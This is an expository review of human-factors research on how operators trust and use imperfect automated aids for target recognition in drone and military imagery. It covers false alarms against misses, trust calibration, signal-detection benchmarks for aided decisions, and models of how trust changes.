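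The joystick result may have another explanation. The aid prone to false alarms sounded in nine trials out of ten, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. A student who expects an alert within seconds, and knows that it will need checking, has good reason to glance at the gauge early. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because these students were slow to decide once the alert came. The students' decisions, however, showed no loss of reliance. When the aid was correctly silent, they agreed with it 92% of the time, compared with 93% for the perfect aid and 82% for the miss-prone one. So the false alarms probably changed where the students looked more than what they concluded from silence.

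Dixon and colleagues review a related experiment in which an imperfect aid helped pilots search for targets, a task closer to aided target recognition. False alarms disrupted the pilots' other tasks at least as much as misses did.

### Noticing, effort and distrust

False alarms might do more harm than the same number of misses. The usual argument starts from the fact that they are easier to notice. An operator zooms in on a box and sees a hay bale, but she may never learn about a truck that the software missed. Checking each false cue also takes effort. After many false alarms, she comes to distrust the software altogether, even when it shows no cue.

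In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) tested the role of noticing errors by making false alarms and misses equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits. Before each image they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat", and after each answer they learned whether it was correct. The researchers measured compliance and reliance by how far the students' criterion moved from its unaided level.

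When the red cues were right 75% of the time, the students ignored the green cues altogether, although the green cues were right 90% of the time. When the red cues were right 95% of the time, the students relied on the green cues, whose accuracy was unchanged. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no significant effect on compliance with the red ones. The false alarms therefore damaged reliance even though they were no easier to notice than the misses.

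Ignoring the green cues hurt the students' performance. Without cues, their sensitivity was between about 1.0 and 1.4, equivalent to being right 69% to 76% of the time, so a green cue was much more reliable than their own judgment. The asymmetry also counts against the idea that the students had a general distrust of the cues, because errors in the green cues should then have reduced compliance with the red ones too. But each group had only 15 students, so the study could have missed a small effect.

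Noticing errors may still matter in the field, where operators, unlike the experiment's participants, are not corrected after every frame. A drone operator sees most of her software's false cues but few of its misses. Even if false alarms and misses have the same effect on people who know about them, she may come to trust the software too little when it draws a box and too much when it doesn't.

Wiczorek and Meyer instead propose that people are afraid of missing something, so any doubt about the machine, whatever the reason for the doubt, makes them check for themselves when it raises no alarm. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), they let 72 students give up two points to see an image again before deciding. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of being right by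 more than ten percentage points.

Half of the students read that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and half that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. When the system was prone to false alarms, the cancer group often re-checked both the system's "target" and "no target" indications, while the tissue group re-checked far less. Across all the systems, students re-checked "no target" indications more often than "target" indications, even when both were right 80% of the time.

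That supports fear of misses as the explanation, since the points at stake were the same in both groups and only the story differed. The evidence is modest, with 12 students per combination of system and story, and Wiczorek and Meyer urge caution. The spillover may still matter to an imagery analyst, whose work is closer to the cancer screening story.

The claim about effort is better supported when the alert is a sound. In a dissertation on alerts for conflicting air traffic, Colcombe found that aids with higher false alarm rates worsened tracking and working memory. Sounds also pulled attention quickly to the alerted display, which hurt performance on the other task. This would explain why Dixon and colleagues' mirror-image aids had such different effects, because one interrupted the students 72 times and the other eight times. A silent box on an image interrupts less, so it is unclear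 how far these effects carry over to target cues.

### Marks on tanks and on houses

The most direct evidence on target cues comes from Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, a study for the US Army's night vision laboratory. The analysis covered 140 people (83 undergraduates and 57 online participants). They had unlimited time to click on every tank they could find in still scenes of grassland with trees and buildings.

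The software marked an object by placing a tank icon above it. Its errors were all misses (tanks without icons) for one group and all false alarms (icons above houses) for the other. Each person first searched nine scenes without icons, then nine scenes with each of six systems, whose reliability ranged from 25% to 100%.

Each set of nine scenes held 36 "targets", with zero to eight per scene. In the false alarm group, a house with an icon counted toward the 36.

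| Stated reliability | Tanks with an icon | Errors | Tanks present, miss group | Tanks present, false alarm group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 27 | 36 | 9 |
| 40% | 14 | 22 (printed as 27) | 36 | 14 |
| 55% | 20 | 16 | 36 | 20 |
| 70% | 25 | 11 | 36 | 25 |
| 85% | 30 | 6 | 36 | 30 |
| 100% | 36 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

The paper lists 14 accurate and 27 inaccurate targets at 40% reliability. The 27 was probably copied by mistake from the line above and should be 22. With 27, 14 of 41 targets would be accurate, a reliability of 34%.

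The table also shows that "reliability" means hit rate for one group and predictive value for the other. The groups saw the same number of errors but different numbers of tanks.

The system's misses never made people less accurate than they had been without icons, even when three tanks in four had no icon. False alarms did make them less accurate, even when the icons were fairly reliable. Overall, people in the false alarm group were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those in the miss group, although every tank they were looking for had an icon above it. They were also twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank.

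Both groups missed more of the distant tanks. False alarms hurt performance most at long range, where they led people to miss more tanks and to click on more of the wrongly marked houses. Monfort and colleagues suggest that people cannot check a mark on an object they can barely see.

People spent an average of 11.8 seconds on each scene. As reliability fell, the miss group searched for longer and the false alarm group for less time. The study has no search times by distance because each scene mixed near and far objects.

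Lower reliability reduced trust to a similar extent in both groups, and neither group trusted the icons more than themselves. Workload ratings were also similar, but the miss group reported that the task drained them more.

Misses, rather than false alarms, made people work harder, and the extra work kept their accuracy up. This contradicts the claim that false alarms do harm by requiring extra effort. Monfort and colleagues think that people in the false alarm group were overwhelmed and gave up early.

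That may be so, but part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation in the design. The false alarm group had an average of one tank to click on per scene at 25% reliability and four at 100%, so they would have finished sooner at 25% even if they searched just as hard. People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, with or without a machine, and only the false alarm group had fewer tanks as reliability fell.

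The finding about wrong clicks has a similar problem. Monfort and colleagues measured the share of clicks that landed on something other than a tank, and concluded that false alarms made people more willing to accept false cues, the reverse of the cry wolf effect. But that share can rise steeply even if people's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose people always click on 95% of marked tanks and 5% of marked houses. At 85% reliability they would make 28.5 right clicks and 0.3 wrong ones, so 1% of clicks would be wrong. At 25% reliability they would make 8.6 right clicks and 1.4 wrong ones, so 14% would be wrong.

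The rise in missed tanks is the study's best evidence that false cues hurt performance, because it counts only real tanks. But rarity and false cues varied together, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The good result for misses also calls for caution because the analysis pools tanks with and without icons. People could have missed more of the unmarked tanks than they would have unaided, and made up for it by missing fewer of the marked ones.

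Monfort and colleagues read the trust ratings as a sign that people were unaware of how much the false alarms had hurt their performance. But people were rating the system, and both systems made the same number of errors at each level, so it was reasonable to rate them similarly. The ratings also cannot show whether trust depends on distance, because people gave them after a whole set of mixed scenes.

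### Why the results differ

De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) also found that people cope well with misses. In their experiment, reviewed by Monfort and colleagues, an aid that missed as many as 70% of the targets still improved visual search compared with no aid. When a scene has many targets, each target the aid marks leaves fewer for the operator to find, and the unmarked targets look the same as they would without the aid. In such scenes, a miss-prone aid can do harm only by changing how people search, as the accurate circles did in the circled-letter experiment.

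Other studies, including Rovira and Parasuraman (2010) and Madhavan and colleagues (2006), found no difference between the two kinds of error. Davenport and Bustamante (2010) found that people could trust a system prone to false alarms more than one prone to misses. Gérard and Manzey (2010), whom Wiczorek and colleagues cite, found that a few misses cut reliance sharply, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the cues' predictive value.

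A later baggage-screening experiment, *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias matches their own*, tried to replicate the finding that people make less use of aids prone to false alarms. People responded faster with a miss-prone aid when a target was present, but there was no general difference in speed or accuracy between the two kinds of error.

The tasks differ in several ways that could produce this split, including how easily people can check a cue. People can quickly dismiss a cue box on a nearby hay bale. False alarms did clear harm in two studies where cues were harder to check. Dixon and colleagues' students had to work out whether a moving needle was within a changing range, and Monfort and colleagues' participants had to tell distant houses from tanks.

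The number of cues probably also matters. The images with circled letters had at most one circle each, and the circles did no harm overall even when seven in eight were wrong. Monfort and colleagues' scenes had up to eight icons. In the older radar experiments, one false cue per image likewise did little harm, but several removed the benefit of cueing.

Some of the remaining differences may depend on which error people fear more. Davenport and Bustamante describe their task as miss-prone. If people often missed targets on their own, they had good reason to prefer an aid that caught nearly all of them, even with false alarms.

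Most of these experiments compare false alarms with an equal number of misses, but designers rarely have that choice. Take the detector with a d′ of 2 from the first section and an image of 1,000 tiles with 20 trucks. Moving its threshold from strict to middle would find three more trucks and add about 88 false cues, or 29 for each extra truck. A soldier searching through the resulting 157 false cues could overlook more trucks than the lower threshold adds, since missing just three of the 17 marked trucks would cancel the gain. Monfort and colleagues warn that soldiers who can adjust the threshold themselves may lower it for fear of missing a target, and they recommend limiting the setting or training soldiers in its effects.

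## Trust and when it is well calibrated

Trust ratings like those in Monfort and colleagues' study are hard to interpret without saying what trust is and what it ought to match.

### Trust, belief and behaviour

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable, meaning she stands to lose something if the agent fails. The agent can be a machine or another person. A drone operator doesn't need to trust software that marks trucks she can already see plainly, because nothing about them is uncertain.

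Other researchers have used "trust" to mean a willingness to take a risk, or the risky act itself. Lee and See separate these meanings using Ajzen and Fishbein's sequence, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Suppose the operator believes that nine in ten of the software's boxes mark real trucks. This belief is the software's perceived reliability. She feels comfortable letting the software guide her, which is trust. She intends to report boxed trucks after only a glance, and when she does, she is depending on the software.

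How much an operator depends on the software can therefore differ from how much she trusts it. She may trust it but still check every box it draws because her orders require her to, or distrust it but follow it anyway because she is also flying the drone and has no time to look.

An operator's confidence in her own ability also affects whether she relies on the software. In haze she may doubt her eyes and follow the software's boxes, and on a clear day she may ignore them, even if her trust in the software stays the same.

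Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does, such as how often its boxes have been right. Process is how it works, such as by scoring patches of the image on their resemblance to trucks in its training images. Purpose is why its designers built it, perhaps to find vehicles in the desert. An operator who knows only its performance in the desert has little warning that it may do badly in a forest, while one who knows its process or purpose might expect it to. Lee and See also report that trust tends to be more fragile when it rests on only one kind of information.

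### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) uses "trust calibration" slightly differently, to mean the process by which a person adjusts her expectations of the machine. The distinction is useful because an operator's trust can match the software's capability by luck on her first day, before she has adjusted her expectations.

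Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose three operators each try three versions of the same software and estimate what share of each version's boxes will be correct.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual predictive value | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Operator A expects | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Operator B expects | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Operator C expects | 30% | 50% | 70% |

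Operator B is right on average but has no resolution, so she overtrusts the worst version and distrusts the best. Operator C has perfect resolution, but her estimate for every version is 20 points too low. C's error is easier to correct because someone can tell her to raise all her estimates, whereas B has to learn to distinguish between the versions.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular time. If the software is good at finding trucks and poor at finding people, an operator with high functional specificity readily accepts the boxes it draws around trucks and inspects the ones it draws around people. She may also trust its boxes without trusting that unmarked areas are empty. Temporal specificity means that her trust changes as conditions alter the machine's capability. An infrared detector may do badly around dusk, when a vehicle and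 the ground can reach the same temperature, so she should trust it less for that half hour and then return to her earlier level of trust.

Lee and See cite two studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the machine's capability and other people's changed little. A general readiness to trust machines doesn't seem to cause poor calibration. In a 1993 experiment by Singh and colleagues, people who scored high on a questionnaire about this readiness detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say this needs testing.

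### Overtrust and misuse, distrust and disuse

Overtrust can lead to misuse, in which a person relies on a machine when they shouldn't. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust can lead to disuse, in which a person rejects a machine that would have helped. Some paper mill operators, for instance, rejected automated controllers and lost part of their benefit.

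In aided target recognition, misuse would include reporting a hay bale as a target because the detector boxed it, without checking the image, or skipping unmarked frames when the detector misses many trucks. Disuse would include switching the boxes off after two false cues in one morning, even though most of the other cues were correct.

Misuse and disuse are behaviours, so neither proves that a person trusts an aid too much or too little. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, gave people screening X-ray images simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and found high disuse of both. People who ignore a machine's advice may simply prefer their own judgement to anyone's. An operator with good sensitivity also loses little accuracy by ignoring a weak aid. With a d′ of 3,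 an operator who made perfect use of an aid with a d′ of 1 would reach only about 3.2.

### Four measures and what they miss

Trust questionnaires ask people to rate how much they trust a machine or how far they agree with statements about it. These ratings are not on the same scale as accuracy, since no predictive value corresponds to five out of seven. A questionnaire can therefore show that trust rises with reliability, or that one group trusts an aid more than another, but it cannot by itself show that anyone trusts the aid too much. It also tends to measure a general impression, as in Monfort and colleagues' study. Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026) argue in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability* that common approaches to trust, which often use qualitative assessments, are poorly suited to fast work in a headset.

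Asking people to estimate the aid's accuracy solves the problem of units, but it measures belief rather than trust, and the answer depends on the wording. For the detector in the earlier 1,000-tile example, "95%" and "27%" are both right, the first as percent correct and the second as predictive value. A better question would be how many of the next ten boxes will mark trucks. Even then, a person may give the right number and not act on it.

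Experimenters can also record how often people agree with the aid when it is right and when it is wrong, but agreement may be a coincidence. Someone with a d′ of 1.5 who never looks at the aid will agree with 77% of its right answers and 23% of its wrong ones, if she favors neither answer and her errors are unrelated to the aid's. That 23% could be mistaken for automation bias. Asking for a first answer without the aid, as Horowitz and Kahn did, avoids this problem, but a drone operator usually sees the aid's box before she has formed an opinion. Reliable aids also make few errors to study, because 100 cues with a predictive value of 95% include only five false ones.

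The remaining measure compares the criterion a person adopts after seeing the aid's answer with the best criterion for that aid. Unlike agreement rates, it shows how far she should have leaned toward the aid's answer. But the experimenter has to estimate her sensitivity and specify how bad each kind of mistake is. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, also point out that any habit of agreeing with the aid will shift the measured criterion. So the criterion, like the accuracy figures in the drone experiment, cannot show whether she copied the aid on some trials or weighed its answer on every trial.

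### A rifle that asks who is there

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) used the criterion to study a combat identification aid. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises the work for Canada's defence research agency. In the real device, a unit on the rifle sends a laser query and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply means "friend". Without a reply, the person may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken.

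The experimenters simulated such a device and recorded how often participants shot enemies and how often they shot friends. They used these two rates to calculate each participant's sensitivity and criterion, then compared the criterion with the best one for the aid's reliability. They told some participants how reliable the aid's feedback was and left others to judge this for themselves.

Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. Those who learned its true reliability trusted the aid and depended on it more appropriately. People who believed the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and people who trusted it more depended on it more. But believed reliability and dependence were not strongly correlated, which Bryant takes as a sign that trust mediates between them.

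Trust may well mediate the effect of belief on dependence, but this pattern is weak evidence that it does. If belief affected dependence only through trust, and trust had a correlation of 0.5 with each, belief and dependence would have a correlation of only 0.25, which a small experiment could easily miss. The same pattern could arise if people who had already decided to use the aid then rated it as trustworthy. Bryant also infers from the weak correlation that trust was poorly calibrated to the aid's true accuracy, but people's difficulty in estimating the aid's reliability is better evidence for that.

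A second experiment varied how the aid was activated and the form of its feedback, to see whether differences between simulated aids and real prototypes mattered. These changes affected people's trust but generally not their dependence on the aid, even though people who trusted it more tended to depend on it more.

The right criterion for a soldier also depends on how common enemies are, just as the predictive value of a cue depends on how common trucks are. Suppose one friendly transponder in ten is broken and there are no civilians. If a soldier meets 50 friends and 50 enemies, five friends and all 50 enemies will fail to reply, so 91% of those who don't reply are enemies. If he meets 90 friends and ten enemies, nine friends and all ten enemies will fail to reply, so only 53% of those who don't reply are enemies.

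With a d′ of 1.5, and if both kinds of mistake were equally bad, his best criterion would lead him to shoot 78% of the silent friends in the first case and 25% in the second. An army would want a much stricter criterion, because it considers shooting a friend the worse mistake. But he can't set any criterion well if he knows only how often transponders fail. Disclosing a reliability figure helped in the laboratory because the experimenters controlled and knew the mix of friends and enemies.

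### The best that a person and an aid could do

The square-root formula used earlier to question the 70% break-even point also gives a benchmark for ideal dependence. If a person's d′ is 1.5, the aid's is 2.0 and their errors are independent, together they could reach

√(1.5² + 2.0²) = √6.25 = 2.5

The person and the aid each have a score for how much an object looks like a target, measured in standard deviations. The gap between the average scores for targets and non-targets, d′, is 1.5 for the person and 2.0 for the aid. The best way to combine the two scores is to multiply each by its d′ and add the results. The gap between the combined averages is then 1.5² + 2.0² = 6.25, and the standard deviation is √6.25 = 2.5, so the combined d′ is 6.25 / 2.5 = 2.5.

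To do this, the person needs the aid's score. A plain box shows only that the score passed a threshold, so it allows somewhat less. Bartlett and McCarley compared people's performance with seven strategies. Five of those strategies would give the following results for this person and this aid.

| Strategy | Joint d′ | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh the aid's score and one's own by their d′ | 2.50 | 89% |
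| Move one's criterion by the ideal amount after each yes or no | 2.27 | 87% |
| Always go with the better of the two, here the aid | 2.00 | 84% |
| When they disagree, follow the aid 84% of the time | 1.91 | 83% |
| When they disagree, flip a coin | 1.74 | 81% |

The person alone would be right 77% of the time, so even the coin improves on her own judgement.

In Bartlett and McCarley's three experiments, 113 adults judged whether images of coloured dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, both alone and with an aid. The aid had a d′ of 3, was right 93% of the time, and gave its answer before the image appeared. The experimenters told participants how accurate the aid was and that they were free to disagree with it, and gave feedback after every trial.

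People were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. With the aid, their sensitivity rose by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the three experiments, but it was still about 1.0 below the ideal each time. It was also 0.24 to 0.37 lower than if they had always followed whichever was better, their own judgment or the aid's. For most of them, that would have meant always copying the aid. In the third experiment, the difference from this strategy fell just short of the researchers' threshold for a credible effect.

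Participants' sensitivity was closest to what they would have achieved by deferring to the aid in 93% of disagreements. But their criterion shifted much less than that strategy predicts, so they probably used a different one. The criterion moved about half as far as it ideally should have after a yes or no from the aid, so they gave the aid too little weight.

People gained about as much from the aid when it gave only its answer, in the second experiment, as when it also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, in the first and third. The numbers may have been hard to use, since the experimenters explained only that a higher one meant the aid was more likely to be correct. In the third experiment, people also won or lost five points on each trial, which made no obvious difference. Bartlett and McCarley later varied the format of the aid's cues and found no effect on how much people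 depended on it (*No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*).

Later work has found the same inefficiency in tasks closer to target recognition. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the result in a simulated security search. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024), people judged whether two faces matched, and their performance was again closest to that of the least efficient strategies.

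*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021) reports that people came close to the ideal with an aid that was little better than chance, and fell further short as the aid improved. Coming close to the ideal with a poor aid doesn't show good judgement, because the aid has so little to add. A person with a d′ of 1.5 who ignores a 60% correct aid still reaches 95% of the ideal sensitivity, but only 39% if she ignores a 96% correct aid. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018) gives the same explanation. It tested aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time, and the two better aids still improved people's sensitivity more than the poor one did.

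The benchmark is too high for most real imagery because it assumes that the operator's and the aid's errors are independent. They were independent in the dot experiments, where a random number generator produced the aid's evidence. In the field, a truck under a camouflage net tends to be hard for both operator and software. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5 among targets and among non-targets, the ideal for the pair in the table falls from 2.5 to about 2.1. At a correlation of 0.75 it falls to 2.0, which the aid reaches alone. An operator who adds little to such an aid may therefore not be using it badly.

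### Does calibrated trust lead to good performance?

The argument for calibrating trust is that people depend on machines they trust and reject those they don't, so if their trust matches what each machine can do, they will depend on it when it is likely to be right and use their own judgement when it isn't. They would then avoid both misuse and disuse, and person and machine together would do better than either alone.

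The dot experiments cast doubt on the last two steps. The participants knew the aid's exact accuracy and still did worse than the aid would have done alone. They may have trusted it less than its accuracy warranted. If so, knowing a machine's accuracy is not enough to calibrate trust in it. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested feedback designed to improve calibration and found that it did not make people's use of automated advice more accurate or add to the benefit of making the automation more transparent.

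Calibration also poses a logical difficulty, because it concerns the machine's general accuracy, but an operator has to decide about one box at a time. If four operators all know that their software has a predictive value of 80%, they know that, on average, 80 of every 100 boxes are on trucks and 20 are on something else.

| Operator | Boxes accepted | False cues caught | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
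| Accepts 80% of boxes at random | 80 | 4 | 68 |
| Accepts every box | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Checks with a d′ of 1.5 and the best criterion | 88 | 9 | 85 |
| Checks with a d′ of 3 and the best criterion | 81 | 17 | 95 |

The operators in the top and bottom rows accept almost the same number of boxes, and both seem perfectly calibrated to software that is right 80% of the time. But one is right 68 times in 100 and the other 95, because only the more accurate operator can tell which boxes are wrong. She has evidence of her own, from the image and from knowing what trucks look like. Calibrating the other operator's trust more exactly would not provide that evidence.

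Showing how confident the software is in each cue could help people calibrate their trust. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people advice on a target detection task from an aid that varied in its stated confidence and in whether it was an "expert" or a "novice". People were more willing to comply with a highly confident expert aid. Responding to stated confidence helps only if the aid is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

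Calibration still has some value. Suppose an operator of the same software has a d′ of 1.5, always checks the boxes, and sets the best criterion for the predictive value she believes the software has. The true value is 80%. In the last column, each rejected truck counts as one unit of harm and each accepted false cue as ten.

| Predictive value she believes | Wrong decisions per 100 boxes | Harm if a false report is ten times as bad |
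|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23 | 65 |
| 70% | 16 | 56 |
| 80% (true) | 15 | 53 |
| 90% | 16 | 61 |
| 95% | 18 | 84 |

If both mistakes are equally bad, misjudging the software's reliability by ten points in either direction leads to about one extra error in 100 boxes, and it would be hard to justify much training to remove so small an error. Someone who thinks the software is no better than chance makes more errors than that. If false reports are much worse than rejected trucks, overtrust does far more harm than distrust. Believing the software is 95% reliable adds 31 units of harm, while believing it is 50% reliable, which is twice as far from the truth, adds only 12. An operator who is unsure how good the software is, and whose false report could get someone killed, does better to assume the lower figure.

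## How trust follows changes in reliability

An operator who knows that 80% of her software's boxes mark real trucks can decide how much to rely on them. If she doesn't have that figure, or it comes from different terrain, she starts with a guess, revises it as boxes turn out to be right or wrong, and has to notice if the software gets better or worse.

### Expecting a machine to be nearly perfect

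The perfect automation schema is a person's existing belief that machines rarely make mistakes. In theory, people who hold it trust a new machine highly, but its errors stand out because they contradict the belief, so trust in the machine falls further than trust in a person would after the same errors.

The idea comes from experiments in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of nearby Army terrain (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001, *A Framework of Automation Use*). Each student saw about 200 slides for three-quarters of a second each, and about half the slides contained a soldier. A "contrast detector" showed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

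In one experiment, students saw the detector's answer before giving their own. The detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Students erred on 27% of slides when it was wrong and 13% when it was right, and its reliability made no difference to this pattern. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that the students were more prone to misuse than disuse. But anyone who gives an aid any weight will do worse when it is wrong. A gap of 14 points is about what would result from copying the detector on one slide in seven, which is too little reliance on an aid that is right 90% of the time. It is more worrying that students seem to have given the 60% detector as much weight as the 90% one.

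In other experiments, students answered first and then saw the detector's answer. At the end, they chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the detector's, with a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides. Even among students who had learned that the detector did far better than they had, 81% chose their own. Nearly a quarter of the students in one experiment explained that they trusted the detector less than themselves.

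This result shows that the students preferred their own judgement, but they gave up little by acting on that preference. If a student was wrong on 20% of slides and the detector on 10%, choosing her own answers would lose her one coupon on average.

The same group's 2002 experiments, with nearly 275 students, compared automated aids with human ones. Students rated the automated aids more favourably, but their performance showed that they disused automated aids more than human ones. The researchers explained this discrepancy by assuming a perfect automation schema, which fits the result but was inferred from it.

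*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three more studies that followed trust from the start. Students at first considered the detector trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable detectors, unless they were told why a detector might err. This explanation made them trust and rely on the detector more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

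Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note that recent studies contradict the earlier evidence for the schema. But *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) reports that people often underestimate how reliable imperfect aids are, and suggests the schema as a possible cause.

People could also underestimate an aid without any such belief. An operator who does not learn the truth can only judge the software by how often it agrees with her. If she is right with probability p, the software is right with probability r, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

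pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

With p at 0.8 and r at 0.9, this comes to 74%. If she treats every disagreement as the software's mistake, a 90% reliable aid will seem 74% reliable to her, and some of the errors she attributes to it will be her own.

Expectations also depend on the machines a person already knows. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) think that experience with ordinary autopilots raised test crews' trust in a self-flying aircraft before they first used it. However, their evidence is ratings from five crew members who reviewed recordings afterwards.

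### What one success or failure does

In a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust after each trial. Trust rose slowly while a pump worked and fell sharply when it failed on the 26th and 40th trials. With so few failures, it was hard to see what determined the size of each fall.

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 people study 150 pictures and then complete 40 trials, identifying in each which of two pictures they had seen before. On each trial, participants chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

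| Own first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure therefore lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. Simple counting gives much the same result, although researchers often describe the difference as a bias towards bad news. Someone who has seen the aid get 15 out of 20 recommendations right would estimate its reliability at 75%. One more success would raise that estimate by 1.2 percentage points, and one more failure would lower it by 3.6. A failure moves the average further than a success whenever most recommendations are right.

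Yang and colleagues also found two influences on trust that they do consider biases. One is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. When people's first answer was right and the aid's was wrong, their trust fell by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong but only 3.7 if it was right (p = 0.01), even though the aid's error was the same in both cases.

The other is a contrast effect, in which people judge the aid against their own first answer on the same trial. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points if their first answer had been wrong and by 1.2 if it had been right (p < 0.001). A wrong recommendation lowered trust slightly more if their first answer had been right, but that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

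The contrast effect may be sensible, because an aid can help an operator only if it is right when she is wrong. Outcome bias is harder to defend, though people probably switch to a wrong recommendation more often when their trust is high, and high trust can fall further. If outcome bias carries over to the field, an operator who notices that the software has marked a hay bale as a truck will lose less trust than one who reports the bale as a truck, even though the software made the same mistake.

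### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned these patterns into a model. It treats trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a random quantity with a Beta distribution, a family of curves whose shape depends on two positive numbers, alpha and beta. Alpha represents the person's good experiences with the machine and beta the bad ones, and both start at values that reflect her initial expectations. The model's prediction is the average of the distribution:

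expected trust = alpha / (alpha + beta)

After a success, alpha grows by a fixed amount, wₛ. After a failure, beta grows by another fixed amount, w_f.

Suppose an operator starts with alpha at 9 and beta at 1, so her trust is 0.90. The software then wrongly boxes a hay bale. If a failure adds 3 to beta, her trust falls to 9/13, or 0.69. If each success adds 1 to alpha, alpha has to reach 36 before her trust is back at 0.90, which takes 27 correct boxes in a row. If the failure had added only 1, her trust would have fallen to 0.82 and recovered after nine correct boxes.

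A failure lowers trust less when it follows a long good record. With alpha at 90 and beta at 10, the same failure would lower her trust only from 0.90 to 0.87, though she would still need 27 correct boxes to return to 0.90.

If 90% of the boxes are right, however, she will see about three more false cues while waiting for those 27 correct ones, so her trust will not recover fully. With a constant reliability of r, it settles at

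rwₛ / [rwₛ + (1 − r)w_f]

With weights of 1 for successes and 3 for failures, her trust settles at 0.75 if the software is 90% reliable. The software would have to be right about 96% of the time to hold her trust at 0.90. If successes and failures had equal weight, her trust would settle at r, the software's reliability.

The ratings Yang and colleagues collected after the 40th trial allow a rough check. The table's last three columns start from 9 and 1 and add 1 for each success.

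| Aid's percent correct | Average trust rating | Model, failure adds 1 | Model, failure adds 2 | Model, failure adds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 57 | 74 | 60 | 50 |
| 80% | 74 | 82 | 71 | 62 |
| 90% | 82 | 90 | 83 | 78 |

With a failure weight of 2, the model comes within about three points of all three averages. The starting values are invented, and trust ratings are not on the same scale as accuracy, so the match only shows that the model can produce realistic numbers. But it suggests that failures lower trust somewhat more than they would if people simply counted successes and failures.

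Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. They steered the drones with a joystick on one display and looked for threats in the drones' images on another, but could see only one display at a time. The drones' warnings were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. To predict one person's trust ratings, the model used the other 38 people's data, the person's own first ten ratings, and every tenth rating after that.

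The model's typical error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Its error was 0.059 with a trust rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25th. These are good predictions, but the comparison was not quite fair to the older models, because Guo and Yang removed the inputs that their data did not contain, such as how often people intervened. They also did not compare the model with simply repeating the person's last rating, which might have done well too because most people's trust levelled off after the early trials.

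The model also fits some people much better than others. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust much as the model predicts, "oscillators" had trust that kept rising and falling, and "disbelievers" gave low ratings throughout, whatever the drones did. Four people almost always reported very little trust. An error averaged over everyone is a poor guide to how such people will respond to a good detector.

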